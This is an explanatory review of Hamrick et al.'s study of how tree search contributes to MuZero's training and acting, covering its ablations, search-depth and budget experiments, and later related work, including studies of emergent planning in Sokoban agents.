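# "On the role of planning in model-based deep reinforcement learning" (Hamrick et al., ICLR 2021)

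## What the study asked and how MuZero plans

In model-based reinforcement learning, a computer program called an agent learns to act by trial and error, helped by a model that predicts what its actions will lead to. Planning, or search, means using the model to imagine different courses of action and compare them. In *On the Role of Planning in Model-Based Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Hamrick and colleagues set out to measure what planning contributes to a successful agent of this kind. They studied MuZero, which had reached superhuman strength at chess, shogi and Go, and record scores on Atari video games, without knowing the rules in advance. All ten researchers worked at DeepMind, the company that developed MuZero. They posted the paper on arXiv in November 2020 and presented it at the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR) in May 2021.

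Many researchers at the time thought planning was necessary for careful reasoning and for generalisation, meaning good performance in situations the agent has not met before. They often argued this from human psychology. In *Analogues of mental simulation and imagination in deep learning* (2019), Hamrick had herself compared model-based methods with mental simulation, the human capacity to imagine what will or could happen, which plays a part in physical reasoning, motor control, memory and language. Her review was hopeful, but she noted that people seem to get a lot out of a handful of incomplete and possibly very inaccurate simulations, while almost all planning algorithms assume a mostly accurate model. She also noted that deep-learning methods often struggled to generalise far beyond their training scenarios.

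Experimental results were inconsistent too. In *When to Trust Your Model*, Janner, Fu and colleagues (2019) trained simulated robots on rollouts, sequences of imagined steps from a learned model. On a hopping robot, single-step rollouts kept much of the benefit of the best schedule of rollout lengths. Rollouts of 200 steps did worse than shorter ones, and at 500 steps the model was too inaccurate for effective learning. The usual explanation is compounding error, in which each imagined step starts from the slightly wrong result of the step before. Yet *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues, 2019), which introduced MuZero, reported that in Go the agent kept improving with searches up to a hundred times longer than those it had trained with.

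Hamrick and colleagues present these two results as a contradiction about depth. This is slightly imprecise, because the Go experiment varied thinking time rather than depth, and on Atari the same agent stopped improving at around 100 imagined paths per decision. But the two teams had also used different tasks, kinds of model and ways of planning, so a reader could not tell which difference mattered. Hamrick and colleagues therefore used a single agent and changed its planning one part at a time.

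### Policies, values and two kinds of planning

In reinforcement learning, an agent repeatedly observes its environment, takes an action and receives a reward (Murphy, 2024, *Reinforcement Learning*). Its policy maps the current state to an action, or to a probability for each action. Its value function estimates the total future reward from a state. Later rewards usually count for less, because a discount factor γ, slightly below 1, multiplies each reward once for every step of delay. The value is then the expected sum r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ and so on. A model predicts the next state and the reward that follow an action. Model-free methods learn a policy or value function directly from experience, without a model. In deep reinforcement learning, neural networks represent these functions.

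An agent can plan with a model at decision time or in the background. In decision-time planning, it uses the model when it has to act. For example, model-predictive control, a classic engineering method, optimises a sequence of actions from the current state, carries out the first and then plans again. In background planning, the agent uses the model to improve its policy, and can then act on that policy without looking ahead. The standard example is Dyna, which Richard Sutton proposed in 1990. In Dyna, the model generates simulated experience, and the agent learns from it much as it would from real experience.

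Hamrick and colleagues say that decision-time planning adapts quickly to new situations, but suspect that it falls short where rewards are rare or strategy spans many moves. Background planning tends to need less real data but, like model-free methods, is brittle when conditions change. Alver and Precup (2022) later compared the two styles in *Understanding Decision-Time vs. Background Planning in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*. They found that decision-time planning did worse than background planning in the classical versions and equally well or better in the modern ones.

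Murphy classifies MuZero as decision-time planning, and it does search before every move. But it also trains on the results of those searches, which is background planning. We therefore can't tell from a high score alone which use of search produced it.

### How MuZero chooses a move

MuZero's predecessor AlphaZero searched with a simulator, a program that applied the true rules of the game. In MuZero a learned model takes the simulator's place. As Schrittwieser and colleagues describe it, the model consists of three functions, all neural networks:

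- The encoder h turns past observations, such as board positions or video frames, into a hidden state, which is an array of numbers.
- The dynamics function g takes a hidden state and a candidate action, and returns a predicted reward and the next hidden state.
- The prediction function f takes a hidden state and returns a value estimate and a policy prior, the network's own action probabilities before any search.

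Training only requires a hidden state to support good predictions of rewards, values and policies. The hidden state doesn't have to resemble the true state of the game or contain enough information to redraw the screen. The dynamics function is deterministic, so it gives one next state for each action, even where the real environment is partly random.

MuZero uses this model inside Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS), which grows a tree of imagined futures from the present situation, the root, one path at a time. Each path is a simulation, and the search budget, B, is the number of simulations per decision. (A "simulation" in this sense normally runs on the learned model and has nothing to do with the simulator.) One simulation goes as follows:

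1. Select. The search moves down from the root, taking the highest-scoring action at each node, until it comes to an action it has not yet tried there.
2. Expand. The dynamics function predicts the reward and the hidden state that follow this action. The prediction function supplies a value and a policy prior for the new state, which joins the tree as a node. The tree stores all earlier predictions, so the model runs only once per simulation.
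3. Back up. The search sums the discounted rewards along the path and adds the discounted value estimate from its end. Each action on the path gains one visit, and its average return, Q, shifts to take in the new estimate.

The score in the selection step comes from a formula known as pUCT. For an action a it is

Q(a) + P(a) × √N / (1 + N(a)) × [c₁ + log((N + c₂ + 1) / c₂)]

Here Q(a) is the average return so far, rescaled to between 0 and 1 using the smallest and largest returns in the tree. P(a) is the policy prior, N(a) is the number of visits to the action, and N is the total number of visits to all actions at the node. The first term favours actions that have done well, and the second favours actions with a high prior and few visits. Hamrick and colleagues kept the original MuZero constants, c₁ = 1.25 and c₂ = 19,652, so the logarithm is negligible at the baseline budgets in their study.

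Suppose that a node offers three actions with four visits between them, so that √N = 2:

| Action | Policy prior | Visits | Rescaled value | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.6 | 3 | 0.5 | 0.5 + 0.6 × 2/4 × 1.25 = 0.875 |
| Second | 0.3 | 1 | 0.7 | 0.7 + 0.3 × 2/2 × 1.25 = 1.075 |
| Third | 0.1 | 0 | 0 | 0 + 0.1 × 2/1 × 1.25 = 0.25 |

The search tries the second action next, although its prior probability is half that of the first. If that path returns only 0.3 on the same scale, the action's average drops to 0.5. The scores then become roughly 0.92, 0.78 and 0.28, and the search goes back to the first action.

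When the search budget runs out, MuZero turns the visit counts at the root into a search policy. Each action's probability is N(a)^(1/T) divided by the sum of the same quantity over all actions, where T is a temperature. If the example is the root and the search stops after the second action's extra visit, the counts are 3, 2 and 0, and with T = 1 the search policy is 0.6, 0.4 and 0. A lower temperature gives more probability to the most visited action, so T = 0.5 gives about 0.69, 0.31 and 0. MuZero then draws its real move from these probabilities. During training, the temperature starts at 1 and falls by 5 per cent every 5,000 learning steps. MuZero also adds a little random noise to the root's prior during training so that the search doesn't rule out unlikely moves.

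### How search and learning feed each other

After each move MuZero records the observation, the action, the reward and the results of the search. To learn, it takes a stored stretch of play, encodes the first observation and runs the model forward for five steps with the actions that the agent really took. At every step it compares three predictions with three targets. The reward target is the reward that the environment gave. The policy target is the search policy. The value target combines the real rewards over the next n steps with the search's own value estimate at the end of them:

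zₜ = rₜ₊₁ + γrₜ₊₂ + … + γⁿ⁻¹rₜ₊ₙ + γⁿvₜ₊ₙ

where v is the average return at the root of the search. The training loss adds the three errors over all the steps, k = 0 to K, plus a small penalty on large network weights θ:

loss = Σₖ [reward error + value error + policy error] + c‖θ‖²

In the worked example, the prior was 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 and the search policy was 0.6, 0.4 and 0, so training on that position would raise the second action's prior and lower the third's. The next search starts from a better prior and better value estimates, so it uses its simulations to explore more promising action sequences and produces a better target. The search also leads the agent into different positions, which become the next training data. Researchers call this kind of loop approximate policy iteration.

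The loop can also pass on mistakes. The third action received a target of zero because the search never tried it, but it may still be a good move. Searches with small budgets often leave actions untried, and for their experiments on the search budget Hamrick and colleagues replaced the visit-count target with one that uses the estimated returns directly.

Hamrick et al. chose MuZero partly because it shares parts with many other methods. When it acts, it plans in a way similar to model-predictive control. Jean-Bastien Grill and colleagues showed in 2020 that its policy update approximates trust-region policy optimisation, a way of changing a policy in limited steps that several recent Dyna-style methods also use. I think these similarities make it reasonable to apply the findings beyond MuZero, but the findings may not carry over, since all the experiments vary a single agent.

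### The tasks, the baselines and the hypotheses

The team tested MuZero on eight tasks chosen to differ in length, how often rewards arrive and how much the starting conditions vary. They tuned the agent separately for each domain and trained it ten times per task with different random seeds. The scores below are medians over those runs.

| Task | What the agent has to do | Search budget (B) | Score at the start of training | Score of full MuZero |
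|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ms. Pacman | Atari game: eat the food in a maze and avoid the ghosts | 50 | 248 | 45,347 |
| Hero | Atari game: cross a mine, clear cave-ins and rescue miners, with sparse rewards | 50 | 8 | 29,917 |
| Minipacman | Toy version of Ms. Pacman with a newly generated maze in each episode | 10 | 6.8 | 310 |
| Sokoban | Push boxes onto targets, where a wrong push can make the puzzle unsolvable | 25 | 0 | 97% of puzzles solved |
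| 9x9 Go | Go on a small board | 150 | 0 | 72% of games won |
| Acrobot | Swing up and balance a double pendulum, with sparse rewards | 50 | 0.5 | 620 |
| Cheetah | Make a two-dimensional cheetah run | 50 | 6.5 | 886 |
| Humanoid | Make a humanoid figure stand up | 50 | 5.4 | 788 |

The opponent in Go was Pachi, a program that plays at strong amateur level. Hamrick and colleagues describe the Atari and control results as competitive with the best published ones. The agent's strength matters for the experiments that follow, because removing planning from a poorly tuned agent would reveal little. Of the eight environments, Hero has the least consistent results. Its ten runs ended between about 16,100 and 37,200 points, so small differences on that game deserve little weight.

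Most of the tasks are close to deterministic, which suits MuZero's model. The exceptions are Minipacman, whose ghosts move partly at random, and Go, where the agent cannot fully predict its opponent. In the Atari games, the agent sees only the last four frames, so it cannot tell, for example, when the ghosts in Ms. Pacman will become dangerous again. The main measure of performance is reward after a large, fixed number of learning steps. The team was not studying how quickly an agent learns from limited data, which is the main concern of much other work on models.

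Hamrick et al. began with three hypotheses. The first was that search helps mainly by producing better targets for the policy, more than by exploring or choosing moves, because comparing the outcomes of different actions shows more precisely which ones deserve credit. They tested this with five variants of MuZero that used search for different purposes. Second, they expected deep and elaborate search to help learning most in Go and Sokoban, so they varied the depth and amount of search. Third, they expected planning with a good enough model to improve zero-shot generalisation, which is performance in new situations without further learning. To test this, they let trained agents search more, gave them the true simulator or a different planner, and put Minipacman agents into unseen mazes.

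## Planning during training compared with planning when acting

MuZero uses search to make training targets, to choose actions while gathering training data, and to choose actions after training. Hamrick and colleagues expected the targets to matter most. To test this, they compared five variants of the agent that differ in where they use the full tree search. In the variants' names, "Learn" means that this search makes the targets, "Data" that it chooses actions during training, and "Eval" that it chooses actions at test time.

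| Variant | Source of training targets | Acts in training with | Acts at test time with | Median score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-Step | One-step lookahead | Policy prior | Policy prior | 46.7% |
| Learn | Full search | Policy prior | Policy prior | 68.5% |
| Data | One-step lookahead | Full search | Policy prior | 66.7% |
| Learn+Data | Full search | Full search | Policy prior | 90.3% |
| Learn+Data+Eval (full MuZero) | Full search | Full search | Full search | 100% |

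A variant that acts without search draws its actions directly from the policy prior. One-step lookahead uses the model only to predict the immediate result of each action, and relies on the value function for everything after that. The One-Step variant is the closest Hamrick et al. could get to a model-free MuZero.

The scores in the last column are medians over the eight tasks. The team first rescaled the results on each task, so that 0 is the score at the start of training and 100 per cent is the score of full MuZero:

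normalised score = (variant − start) / (full MuZero − start)

On Acrobot, for example, Learn+Data scored 202.66, full MuZero 620.07 and an untrained agent 0.54. Learn+Data's normalised score is therefore (202.66 − 0.54) / (620.07 − 0.54), or 32.6 per cent.

Using full search during training either to compute learning targets or to choose actions raises the median score by 20 points or slightly more, and using it for both raises it by 43.6. Adding search at test time raises it by another 9.7 points, so most of the benefit of planning on a typical task comes through training. The evidence that targets matter most is much weaker. Learn (full search for targets only) beat Data (full search for training actions only) by just 1.8 points at the median, and Data did better on five of the eight tasks.

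The team also ran an analysis of variance, a statistical test of which factors go with differences in score, on 400 results (eight tasks, five variants and ten runs each). All three uses of search had a clear effect, which was strongest for targets, slightly weaker for actions in training and weakest for actions at test time. The team found no interaction between the two training uses, so their benefits roughly add together. Adding the separate gains of Learn and Data to the One-Step score gives 88.5 per cent, close to the combination's 90.3. However, the team assumed in this analysis that each use of search has the same effect on every task, and the scores for individual tasks look very different.

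### Differences between tasks

The tasks below run from the lowest Learn+Data score to the highest.

| Task | Learn+Data | Data | Learn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acrobot | 32.6% | 27.7% | −0.1% |
| 9x9 Go | 55.5% | 34.5% | 48.8% |
| Humanoid | 87.7% | 86.2% | 77.3% |
| Sokoban | 88.1% | 0.0% | 69.4% |
| Ms. Pacman | 92.5% | 57.7% | 46.0% |
| Cheetah | 94.8% | 75.7% | 88.8% |
| Minipacman | 96.8% | 104.9% | 67.6% |
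| Hero | 100.3% | 109.4% | 91.9% |

With eight tasks, the median is the midpoint between the fourth and fifth scores. For Learn+Data those are Sokoban and Ms. Pacman, so the scores on Acrobot and Go could drop to zero without changing the median, even though search at test time matters most on these two tasks. Without it, the agent scores only a third as much on Acrobot and wins 40 per cent of its Go games instead of 72. Unlucky runs can't explain these gaps, because the best of the ten runs without test-time search reached 291 points on Acrobot and won 44 per cent of games in Go, while the worst runs with it reached 591 points and 70 per cent.

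In Sokoban, the agent keeps 88.1 per cent of the full score when it acts without test-time search, but it fails to solve 15 per cent of the puzzles, compared with 3 per cent when it searches. On Hero, the agent loses nothing when it acts without search.

The Data variant scored 0.0 in Sokoban, so good examples of play did not help there without good targets. The Learn variant scored about zero on Acrobot, where rewards are sparse. However, Data scored higher than full MuZero on Minipacman and on Hero, where results were erratic. From the overall pattern, Hamrick and colleagues suggest that Dyna-style methods that plan only to update their policy may also gain from planning their actions during training.

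### Limits of the comparison

The other four variants differ from One-Step both in how they use search and in how their models were trained. One-Step's model was trained to predict one step ahead, while theirs were trained to predict five. Training a model to predict further ahead may improve the network's internal representations even if no search uses the predictions. The gains of Learn and Data over One-Step therefore can't be attributed to search alone, and Hamrick et al. attribute part of them to the multi-step model. A sixth variant, with a five-step model but One-Step's way of learning and acting, would have separated the two effects. Comparisons among the other four variants don't have this problem, since all of them use five-step models.

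Hamrick et al. also didn't test an agent that searches only at test time. The last 9.7 points measure what search adds to a policy already trained to copy search results. Such a policy may have little left to gain, so search might add more to a weaker one.

Unlike many other learned models, MuZero's doesn't predict observations. To see whether this affected the results, Hamrick and colleagues trained a version that also had to reconstruct observations from its hidden states. They reran Learn, Learn+Data and full MuZero with this model on five tasks (Minipacman, Sokoban, Acrobot, Cheetah and Humanoid). Early learning was faster on every task except Humanoid, but final scores barely changed, apart from Learn on Acrobot, which now earned some reward. The team concluded that the original model had been too poor on Acrobot, so its errors compounded when the search was used to work out which actions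 led to reward. The results support the ranking of these three variants, but the team didn't rerun One-Step or Data, or test any variant on Go or the Atari games with the new model.

### Giving trained agents more search

To test whether the gain from test-time search was modest because the agents searched too little, Hamrick and colleagues let fully trained agents run up to 625 simulations per decision on the learned model. In this test, 100 per cent was the score of the same trained agents with their usual number of simulations.

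At the usual budget, the agents beat agents without search by 7.4 percentage points. But with 625 simulations, they scored a median of 4.7 points lower than at the usual budget. With more simulations, scores rose slightly on Acrobot and Sokoban, fell on Minipacman, and showed no clear trend on the other four tasks. Minipacman also had the largest increase in search, since 625 simulations is 62.5 times its training budget, compared with 25 times for Sokoban and 12.5 times for the Atari and control tasks.

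This test did not include Go, where Schrittwieser et al. had already found that longer searches help, so both medians leave out a task that benefits greatly from planning. For the other tasks, Hamrick et al. suspected that errors in the learned model were compounding, and suggested that spare computing power might be better used for further training on stored experience.

### Why a larger search can do worse

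He, Moerland and colleagues (2023) measured such errors directly in *What model does MuZero learn?*. They trained MuZero to balance a pole on a cart (Cart Pole), land a spacecraft (Lunar Lander) and play the Atari game Breakout. They compared the rewards the model predicted for a sequence of actions with the rewards the environment gave. The predictions were very accurate over short sequences and got worse over longer ones, even for the agent's usual behaviour. They were worst for sequences the agent would rarely choose. In Cart Pole and Lunar Lander, models from early in training also misjudged the better policies the same agent learned later. This limits what planning can achieve, because a search can't find a better policy if the model gives that policy the wrong value.

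To see how much the model contributed, He et al. removed the value function from the search and estimated values with random play inside the model. They ran this search both with the policy prior and with equal probabilities for all actions. Without the prior, search on the learned model failed completely in Lunar Lander and Breakout. With the prior, it improved on the prior's own choices in Cart Pole and Lunar Lander, though by much less than search on the true environment did, and it did not improve on them in Breakout. The prior helps because it keeps the search close to familiar actions, for which the model is more accurate.

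A larger search budget could weaken this protection, because the exploration bonus in MuZero's selection formula grows for untried actions as the search continues. With returns scaled from 0 to 1, the bonus for an untried action with a prior of 1 per cent rises from about 0.09 after 50 visits to the node to 0.32 after 625. A long search will therefore try actions that a short one ignores, and the model is least reliable for these actions.

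Test-time search still helped. With the value function in place, full MuZero clearly outperformed its policy prior alone in all three of these environments throughout training. But He and colleagues speculate that the model helps MuZero mainly by giving it a better representation of values and policies. If they are right, training the model over five steps could explain much of the gap between One-Step and the other variants.

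Guei, Ju and colleagues (2024) asked in *Demystifying MuZero Planning* how MuZero can play so well with an inaccurate model. They trained agents on two board games, 9x9 Go and Gomoku (five in a row), and three Atari games, Breakout, Ms. Pacman and Pong, and added a decoder that turns hidden states back into pictures. The pictures stayed close to the real game in the board games, but in the Atari games they drifted away from it once the model predicted beyond the five steps it was trained on.

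Guei and colleagues attribute this to the search averaging many value estimates, so that overestimates and underestimates partly cancel. In Go, averages over 15 or 30 imagined steps had much smaller errors than single estimates. Planning can correct the model's errors in this sense, but averaging can't remove errors that are always in the same direction, and it made no difference in Pong. They measured the effect along moves from real games, so their result doesn't cover the unlikely actions that caused problems in He and colleagues' experiments.

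In a separate study, agents kept improving with more simulations in Go and Gomoku, stayed the same in Pong, and got worse in Breakout and Ms. Pacman once the search budget reached thousands of simulations. The Ms. Pacman agent in that study scored only about 4,500 points, a tenth of what Hamrick's team reached, so the budget at which performance starts to fall may be different for stronger agents. Still, the results fit the idea that extra search helps only where the model is accurate enough.

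### Later evidence on planning when acting

In *Understanding and Improving Model-Based Deep Reinforcement Learning*, a summary of this line of work for a talk, Hamrick (2023) called planning "incredibly useful" during training but "only useful for decisions made in the moment under certain circumstances". She said this went against her team's intuitions.

Alver and Precup found that modern decision-time planning equals or beats background planning. Their comparison doesn't separate planning during training from planning when acting the way the five MuZero variants do, so their result doesn't necessarily conflict with Hamrick et al.'s. They count any algorithm that plans while it acts as decision-time planning, even if it also learns from its plans. They give three reasons for their result: better ways of planning, value updates that use only real experience, and the chance to improve on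 the learned policy at test time. Only the last is necessarily a benefit of planning when acting.

An experiment with simulated robots comes closer to doing so. In *Second Thoughts*, Tran and Yu (2026) built an agent that plans only while it gathers training data, like the Data variant, and acts in tests with its learned policy alone. During training, it carries out a planned action only if the predicted advantage is clearly larger than the normal variation in the policy's predicted returns. On three precise manipulation tasks, this agent succeeded in 53 per cent of tests, compared with 32 per cent for a version that accepted every plan and 8 per cent for the base agent, which doesn't plan. The full method also rewards exploration, but an agent with that bonus and no planning succeeded in only 6 per cent.

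Tran and Yu also measured how much planning helped when the agent was choosing actions. They started the planner and the policy from identical states, and the planned action did better in about a third of decisions. In 1,800 longer trials of 50 steps, selective planning turned 44 failures into successes and 13 successes into failures, a net gain of 1.7 percentage points. Accepting every plan turned 25 failures into successes and 31 successes into failures. For this agent, planning was far more useful for generating training data than for choosing the next action.

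*Beyond Visual Quality* (Yuan, Yuan et al., 2026) studied test-time planning with a robot model that generates actions together with images of their expected results. The researchers returned a simulated robot to 48 recorded situations and tried 16 candidate actions in each. Choosing at random succeeded 68.9 per cent of the time, and choosing perfectly would have raised this to 79.2 per cent. All of the difference came from six situations. In each of the other 42, the candidates either all succeeded or all failed, so comparing them could not have helped.

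Practical rules for choosing among candidates captured little of this potential. On 24 household tasks, an agent using the best rule to choose among four candidates succeeded 66.8 per cent of the time, compared with 65.9 per cent for an agent that generated one candidate and carried it out. The uncertainty range for the difference ran from a loss of 1.5 percentage points to a gain of 3.2, so the experiment doesn't establish that generating four candidates helped. This kind of planning is much simpler than MuZero's tree search, and a better scoring rule might improve success more.

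If only some decisions benefit from planning, an agent can save computation by planning only for those. In *Finding the Time to Think*, Muppidi, Darwish and colleagues (2026) trained a small network to choose the search budget in games that keep moving while the agent searches. With this network, the agent scored 2,370 in Pac-Man and 45.6 in Tetris, compared with 2,149 and 27.6 for the best fixed budget. The agents searched with a true simulator, so the experiment measures the effect of delay without model error.

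Another way to reduce the computation is to move the work of the search into training. In *LePlanner*, Bansal, Naphade and colleagues (2026) trained a controller that drafts a plan, checks it with a learned model and revises it three times. They compared it with a standard search that samples many action sequences and repeatedly refines the best ones. The controller needed 20 model steps per plan instead of 45,000 and ran 3 to 49 times faster on four simulated tasks. Its success rate also depended less on how often it replanned. On a task of pushing an object into place, the controller succeeded in 94 per cent of trials and the search in 34 per cent when both replanned after every block of actions. When both carried out five blocks before replanning, the controller succeeded in 88 per cent and the search in 90 per cent.

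## How deep and elaborate the search needs to be

Search contributes most during training, but a full tree search is expensive. Hamrick and colleagues therefore tested how much search the training needs. They varied three settings:

- **Tree depth** (D_tree) is how many steps ahead the search may look: 1, 2, 3, 5 or unlimited. At the limit, the search stops and relies on the value function for everything beyond. This setting tests the importance of looking far ahead.
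- **Exploration depth** (D_UCT) is how far down the tree the search chooses actions with pUCT, the formula that weighs promising actions against little-tried ones: 1, 2, 3, 6 steps or unlimited. Below that depth, it draws actions from the policy prior. With a setting of 1, the search compares actions only at the root and then follows the agent's usual behaviour, so this setting tests the importance of elaborate search.
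- **Training budget** (B) is the number of simulations per decision during training.

When the team varied tree depth, they changed exploration depth with it and kept the budget at its usual level. In the other two experiments, tree depth was unlimited. The budget experiment used an exploration depth of 1, except in Go, where exploration depth was unlimited.

All the agents used search during training, both to make targets and to choose actions, but not when they were scored, so the scores measure how well each kind of search trains the policy prior. They can't be used to tell whether a weaker search lowers scores through worse targets or worse training data, because each change to the search affected both. In these experiments, 100 per cent is the Learn+Data agent's score.

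### Results by task

The table gives the rank correlation between each setting and reward, which measures how consistently reward rises or falls as the setting increases, not by how much. A value of 1 means reward always rises, and −1 means it always falls.

| Task | Tree depth | Exploration depth | Training budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9x9 Go | 0.96 | 0.52 | 0.48 |
| Sokoban | 0.59 | −0.02 | 0.87 |
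| Acrobot | 0.55 | 0.15 | 0.76 |
| Ms. Pacman | 0.52 | −0.26 | 0.61 |
| Humanoid | −0.01 | −0.05 | 0.88 |
| Cheetah | −0.14 | −0.25 | 0.76 |
| Hero | −0.27 | 0.00 | 0.75 |
| Minipacman | −0.88 | −0.06 | 0.70 |

Deeper trees helped in Go, Sokoban, Acrobot and Ms. Pacman, and hurt in Minipacman. The team found no reliable trend in the other three tasks, although very deep trees seemed to do worse in Hero. The differences were small in most tasks, and even in Sokoban and Go a depth of two was enough for reasonable performance. This is less surprising in Sokoban because the agent has five actions, so at most 30 imagined positions lie within two steps, and its usual 25 simulations could cover most of them.

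The harm in Minipacman is consistent with the Data variant's success there with one-step targets. The harm may occur because MuZero's deterministic model can't represent the ghosts' random moves.

The earlier comparison didn't include a variant with one-step lookahead and a five-step model, but agents with a tree depth of one come close. Because depth mattered little in most tasks, One-Step's low score may be due in large part to its one-step model. The comparison isn't exact, since these agents also used their shallow search to choose actions during training.

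Exploration depth made a difference only in Go, and the evidence there is borderline (p = 0.06 after correction for testing eight tasks). In the other seven tasks, comparing actions at the root of the search tree was enough. Hamrick et al. ran five agents per setting in Go and ten in the other tasks, so a real effect would have been harder to detect in Go. They note that Thomas Anthony and colleagues also found deeper exploration important in Hex, another board game.

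Larger search budgets during training helped in every task, but performance in many tasks fell again when the budget became too large. In Go, the correlation between budget and performance is low partly because it excludes budgets above 50 simulations, and the agent didn't learn with small budgets. In Ms. Pacman, by contrast, two simulations per decision were enough to learn well.

### Learning from a few simulations

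MuZero normally trains its policy on visit counts, which carry little information after two simulations. Suppose three actions have prior probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. The search tries the first two once each and estimates returns of 0.5 and 0.7. The visit counts give a target of 0.5, 0.5 and 0, which does not reflect the second action's higher estimated return.

The target that Hamrick and colleagues used instead in the budget experiment comes from maximum a posteriori policy optimisation (MPO), an existing method of updating policies:

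new probability ∝ P(a) × exp(Q(a) / 0.1)

In the example, this gives about 0.21, 0.79 and almost 0, so the policy learns to prefer the second action. The team set Q to zero for untried actions, which worked better than using the value function's estimate. They acknowledge that setting Q to zero biases the target and that tuning the constant 0.1 for each task might improve results at small budgets. The experiment may therefore underestimate how much an agent can learn from a few simulations.

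*Policy Improvement by Planning with Gumbel* (Danihelka et al., 2022) presents a more principled solution. It first shows why searching only the most probable actions can fail. Suppose three actions have true values of 0, 0 and 1, and prior probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. Sampling an action from the prior gives an average value of 0.2. Searching only the two most probable actions and taking the better one gives 0, because the third action is left out.

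Their agent, Gumbel MuZero, instead chooses which actions to try at random, as follows:

1. Draw a random number g(a) for each action from the Gumbel distribution. The action with the highest g(a) + log P(a) is then an ordinary random draw from the prior, and the n highest are n different draws.
2. Use the search to estimate the value q(a) of each of these n actions.
3. Choose the one with the highest g(a) + log P(a) + σ(q(a)), where σ is any function that increases with q.

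Without the last term, the choice would be a draw from the prior. Adding the term can only move the choice to an action with at least as high a value, so if the value estimates are correct, the agent does at least as well as its prior on average. In the example with two simulations, the search includes the third action about 49 per cent of the time. If σ gives enough weight to value, the agent earns about 0.49 instead of 0.2.

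When the search budget allows repeated visits, Gumbel MuZero divides the search into rounds and drops the worse half of the actions after each. It also changes the training target by giving untried actions an estimate of the current policy's value instead of zero, so the search counts neither for nor against them. Hamrick's team had found that using the value function for these actions did worse than using zero. Danihelka and colleagues also got worse results with the value network's raw output, and used a better estimate.

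In 9x9 Go, ordinary MuZero failed to learn with 16 or fewer simulations per move, while Gumbel MuZero learned reliably with two. In Ms. Pacman, ordinary MuZero failed with four or fewer, while Gumbel MuZero needed only two. With two simulations in Go, the agent tries two moves once each, so it learns from looking only one move ahead. This suggests that ordinary MuZero fails at small budgets because of how it uses the search results, rather than because the search is too shallow. But the Go agents used 800 simulations per move in testing, so the result applies to the search needed for learning, not for playing.

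*On Reinforcement Learning for the Game of 2048* (2022) combines Gumbel planning with a version of MuZero for games with chance events. The combined agent learned 2048 with two simulations, while the version without Gumbel planning did not. *Iterative Gumbel Planning for Continuous Control* (2026) uses the same kind of search for tasks with continuous actions.

### How strong is the result in Go?

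Hamrick and colleagues say that two-step planning shows "surprisingly strong performance even in Go", but they used a 9x9 board, much smaller than the standard 19x19. Their scores are also relative to a reference agent, Learn+Data, which won only 40 per cent of its games (full MuZero won 72 per cent), so an agent could score 100 per cent and still lose most of its games.

Deeper search almost always produced a better policy in Go (correlation 0.96). Two-step search can still train a policy prior reasonably well compared with full search, but the experiment supports this only for a small board.

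Two-step search also accounts for reward beyond two steps, because the value function estimates all later reward. The value function is learned from real games, so a shallow search with a good one may find a move that leads to reward much later.

### Simple planning or easy benchmarks?

Hamrick et al. conclude from these experiments that simple, shallow planning may often be enough. A search with an exploration depth of 1 doesn't need a tree, so it is much easier to run in parallel. A search with a tree depth of 1 can be replaced by model-free techniques, so some tasks may not require model-based learning for strong final performance.

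*Muesli* (Hessel, Danihelka et al., 2021) strongly supports this view. Its agent learns a model similar to MuZero's, but looks only one step ahead when it updates its policy and doesn't search when it acts. It matched MuZero's performance on 57 Atari games while running about as fast as a model-free agent. The largest runs used only two random seeds, but testing on 57 games gives broader evidence than testing on two.

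Second, the team concludes that popular benchmarks may not test sophisticated reasoning, even when they seem to require it. Their main example is Sokoban, where the agent's performance dropped relatively little when it acted without search. They recommend testing agents on a wider range of tasks that require different kinds of reasoning.

Both conclusions can be true, but if the benchmarks rarely require deep search, success with shallow search on them is little evidence that it would work on harder problems. Schrittwieser and colleagues had already found that long searches helped more in Go than in Ms. Pacman, and suggested from this that models help most where planning must be precise.

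### Does an agent need a built-in planner?

The study also came up in a debate about whether a transformer, the type of network behind large language models, could reach general intelligence. In the post *Can you get AGI from a Transformer?*, the researcher Steven Byrnes pointed out that AlphaZero uses tree search because engineers programmed it to. A recurrent network, which feeds its own output back into itself, could in principle learn to imitate the search, but Byrnes guessed, with low confidence, that it might be a million times less efficient. He also argued that a transformer's fixed number of layers limits how long it can process a problem. After discussion, he narrowed the first claim to specific network architectures, and in 2023 he warned readers not to assume he still held the post's views.

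Gwern, an independent writer on AI, took the other side and cited Hamrick et al.'s paper as evidence on why agents use planning. He argued that a network can become as strong as tree search without searching, because training can build the results of search into it. In his view, the network accounts for almost all of the agent's strength, and search mainly corrects an occasional blind spot. He thought a deeper or more recurrent network would approximate search still better.

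A critic replied that Schrittwieser et al. had not tested MuZero's network without search in chess or Go, and that AlphaGo Zero, an earlier program, was not very strong without search. The critic also pointed to Hamrick et al.'s own Go result, in which the agent without search was weaker than Pachi.

The study supports Gwern on most of its tasks and the critic on Go. It shows that a network can learn much of what a search finds. However, even the agents that acted without search had been trained using it, so the study can't settle whether agents need a built-in planner or can learn to plan without one.

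### Networks that learn to plan

More direct evidence comes from Sokoban agents with no built-in planner or explicit model. They use Deep Repeated ConvLSTM (DRC), a recurrent network that Arthur Guez and colleagues introduced in 2019. Its internal grid matches the puzzle's board. The version in the following studies has three layers and runs them three times before each move.

Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, tested whether such an agent plans, meaning that it forms possible sequences of actions, evaluates their consequences and acts on the result. They trained linear probes, simple classifiers that read information from a network's internal activity, to predict the direction from which the agent would next enter each square and the direction in which a box would next leave it. The probes did far better than similar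 classifiers that were given only the board, so the network had already computed much of the agent's future route.

These predictions formed connected paths from boxes to targets. When the team made the agent wait five steps before moving, the predictions became more accurate. In some puzzles, the agent appeared to start with an obvious route, find it blocked and switch to another.

To test whether the plans affected behaviour, Bush and colleagues built puzzles with a short and a long solution, which the agent normally solved the short way. They then added the probes' directions to the network's activity to make it represent the long route. Depending on the layer, the agent took the long route in 90 to 99 per cent of puzzles about its own path, and in 56 to 81 per cent of those about a box's path. Random changes of similar size succeeded in at most 34 per cent. This is good evidence that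 the agent acts on its plans, but the evidence that it evaluates alternatives is weaker because it rests mostly on examples.

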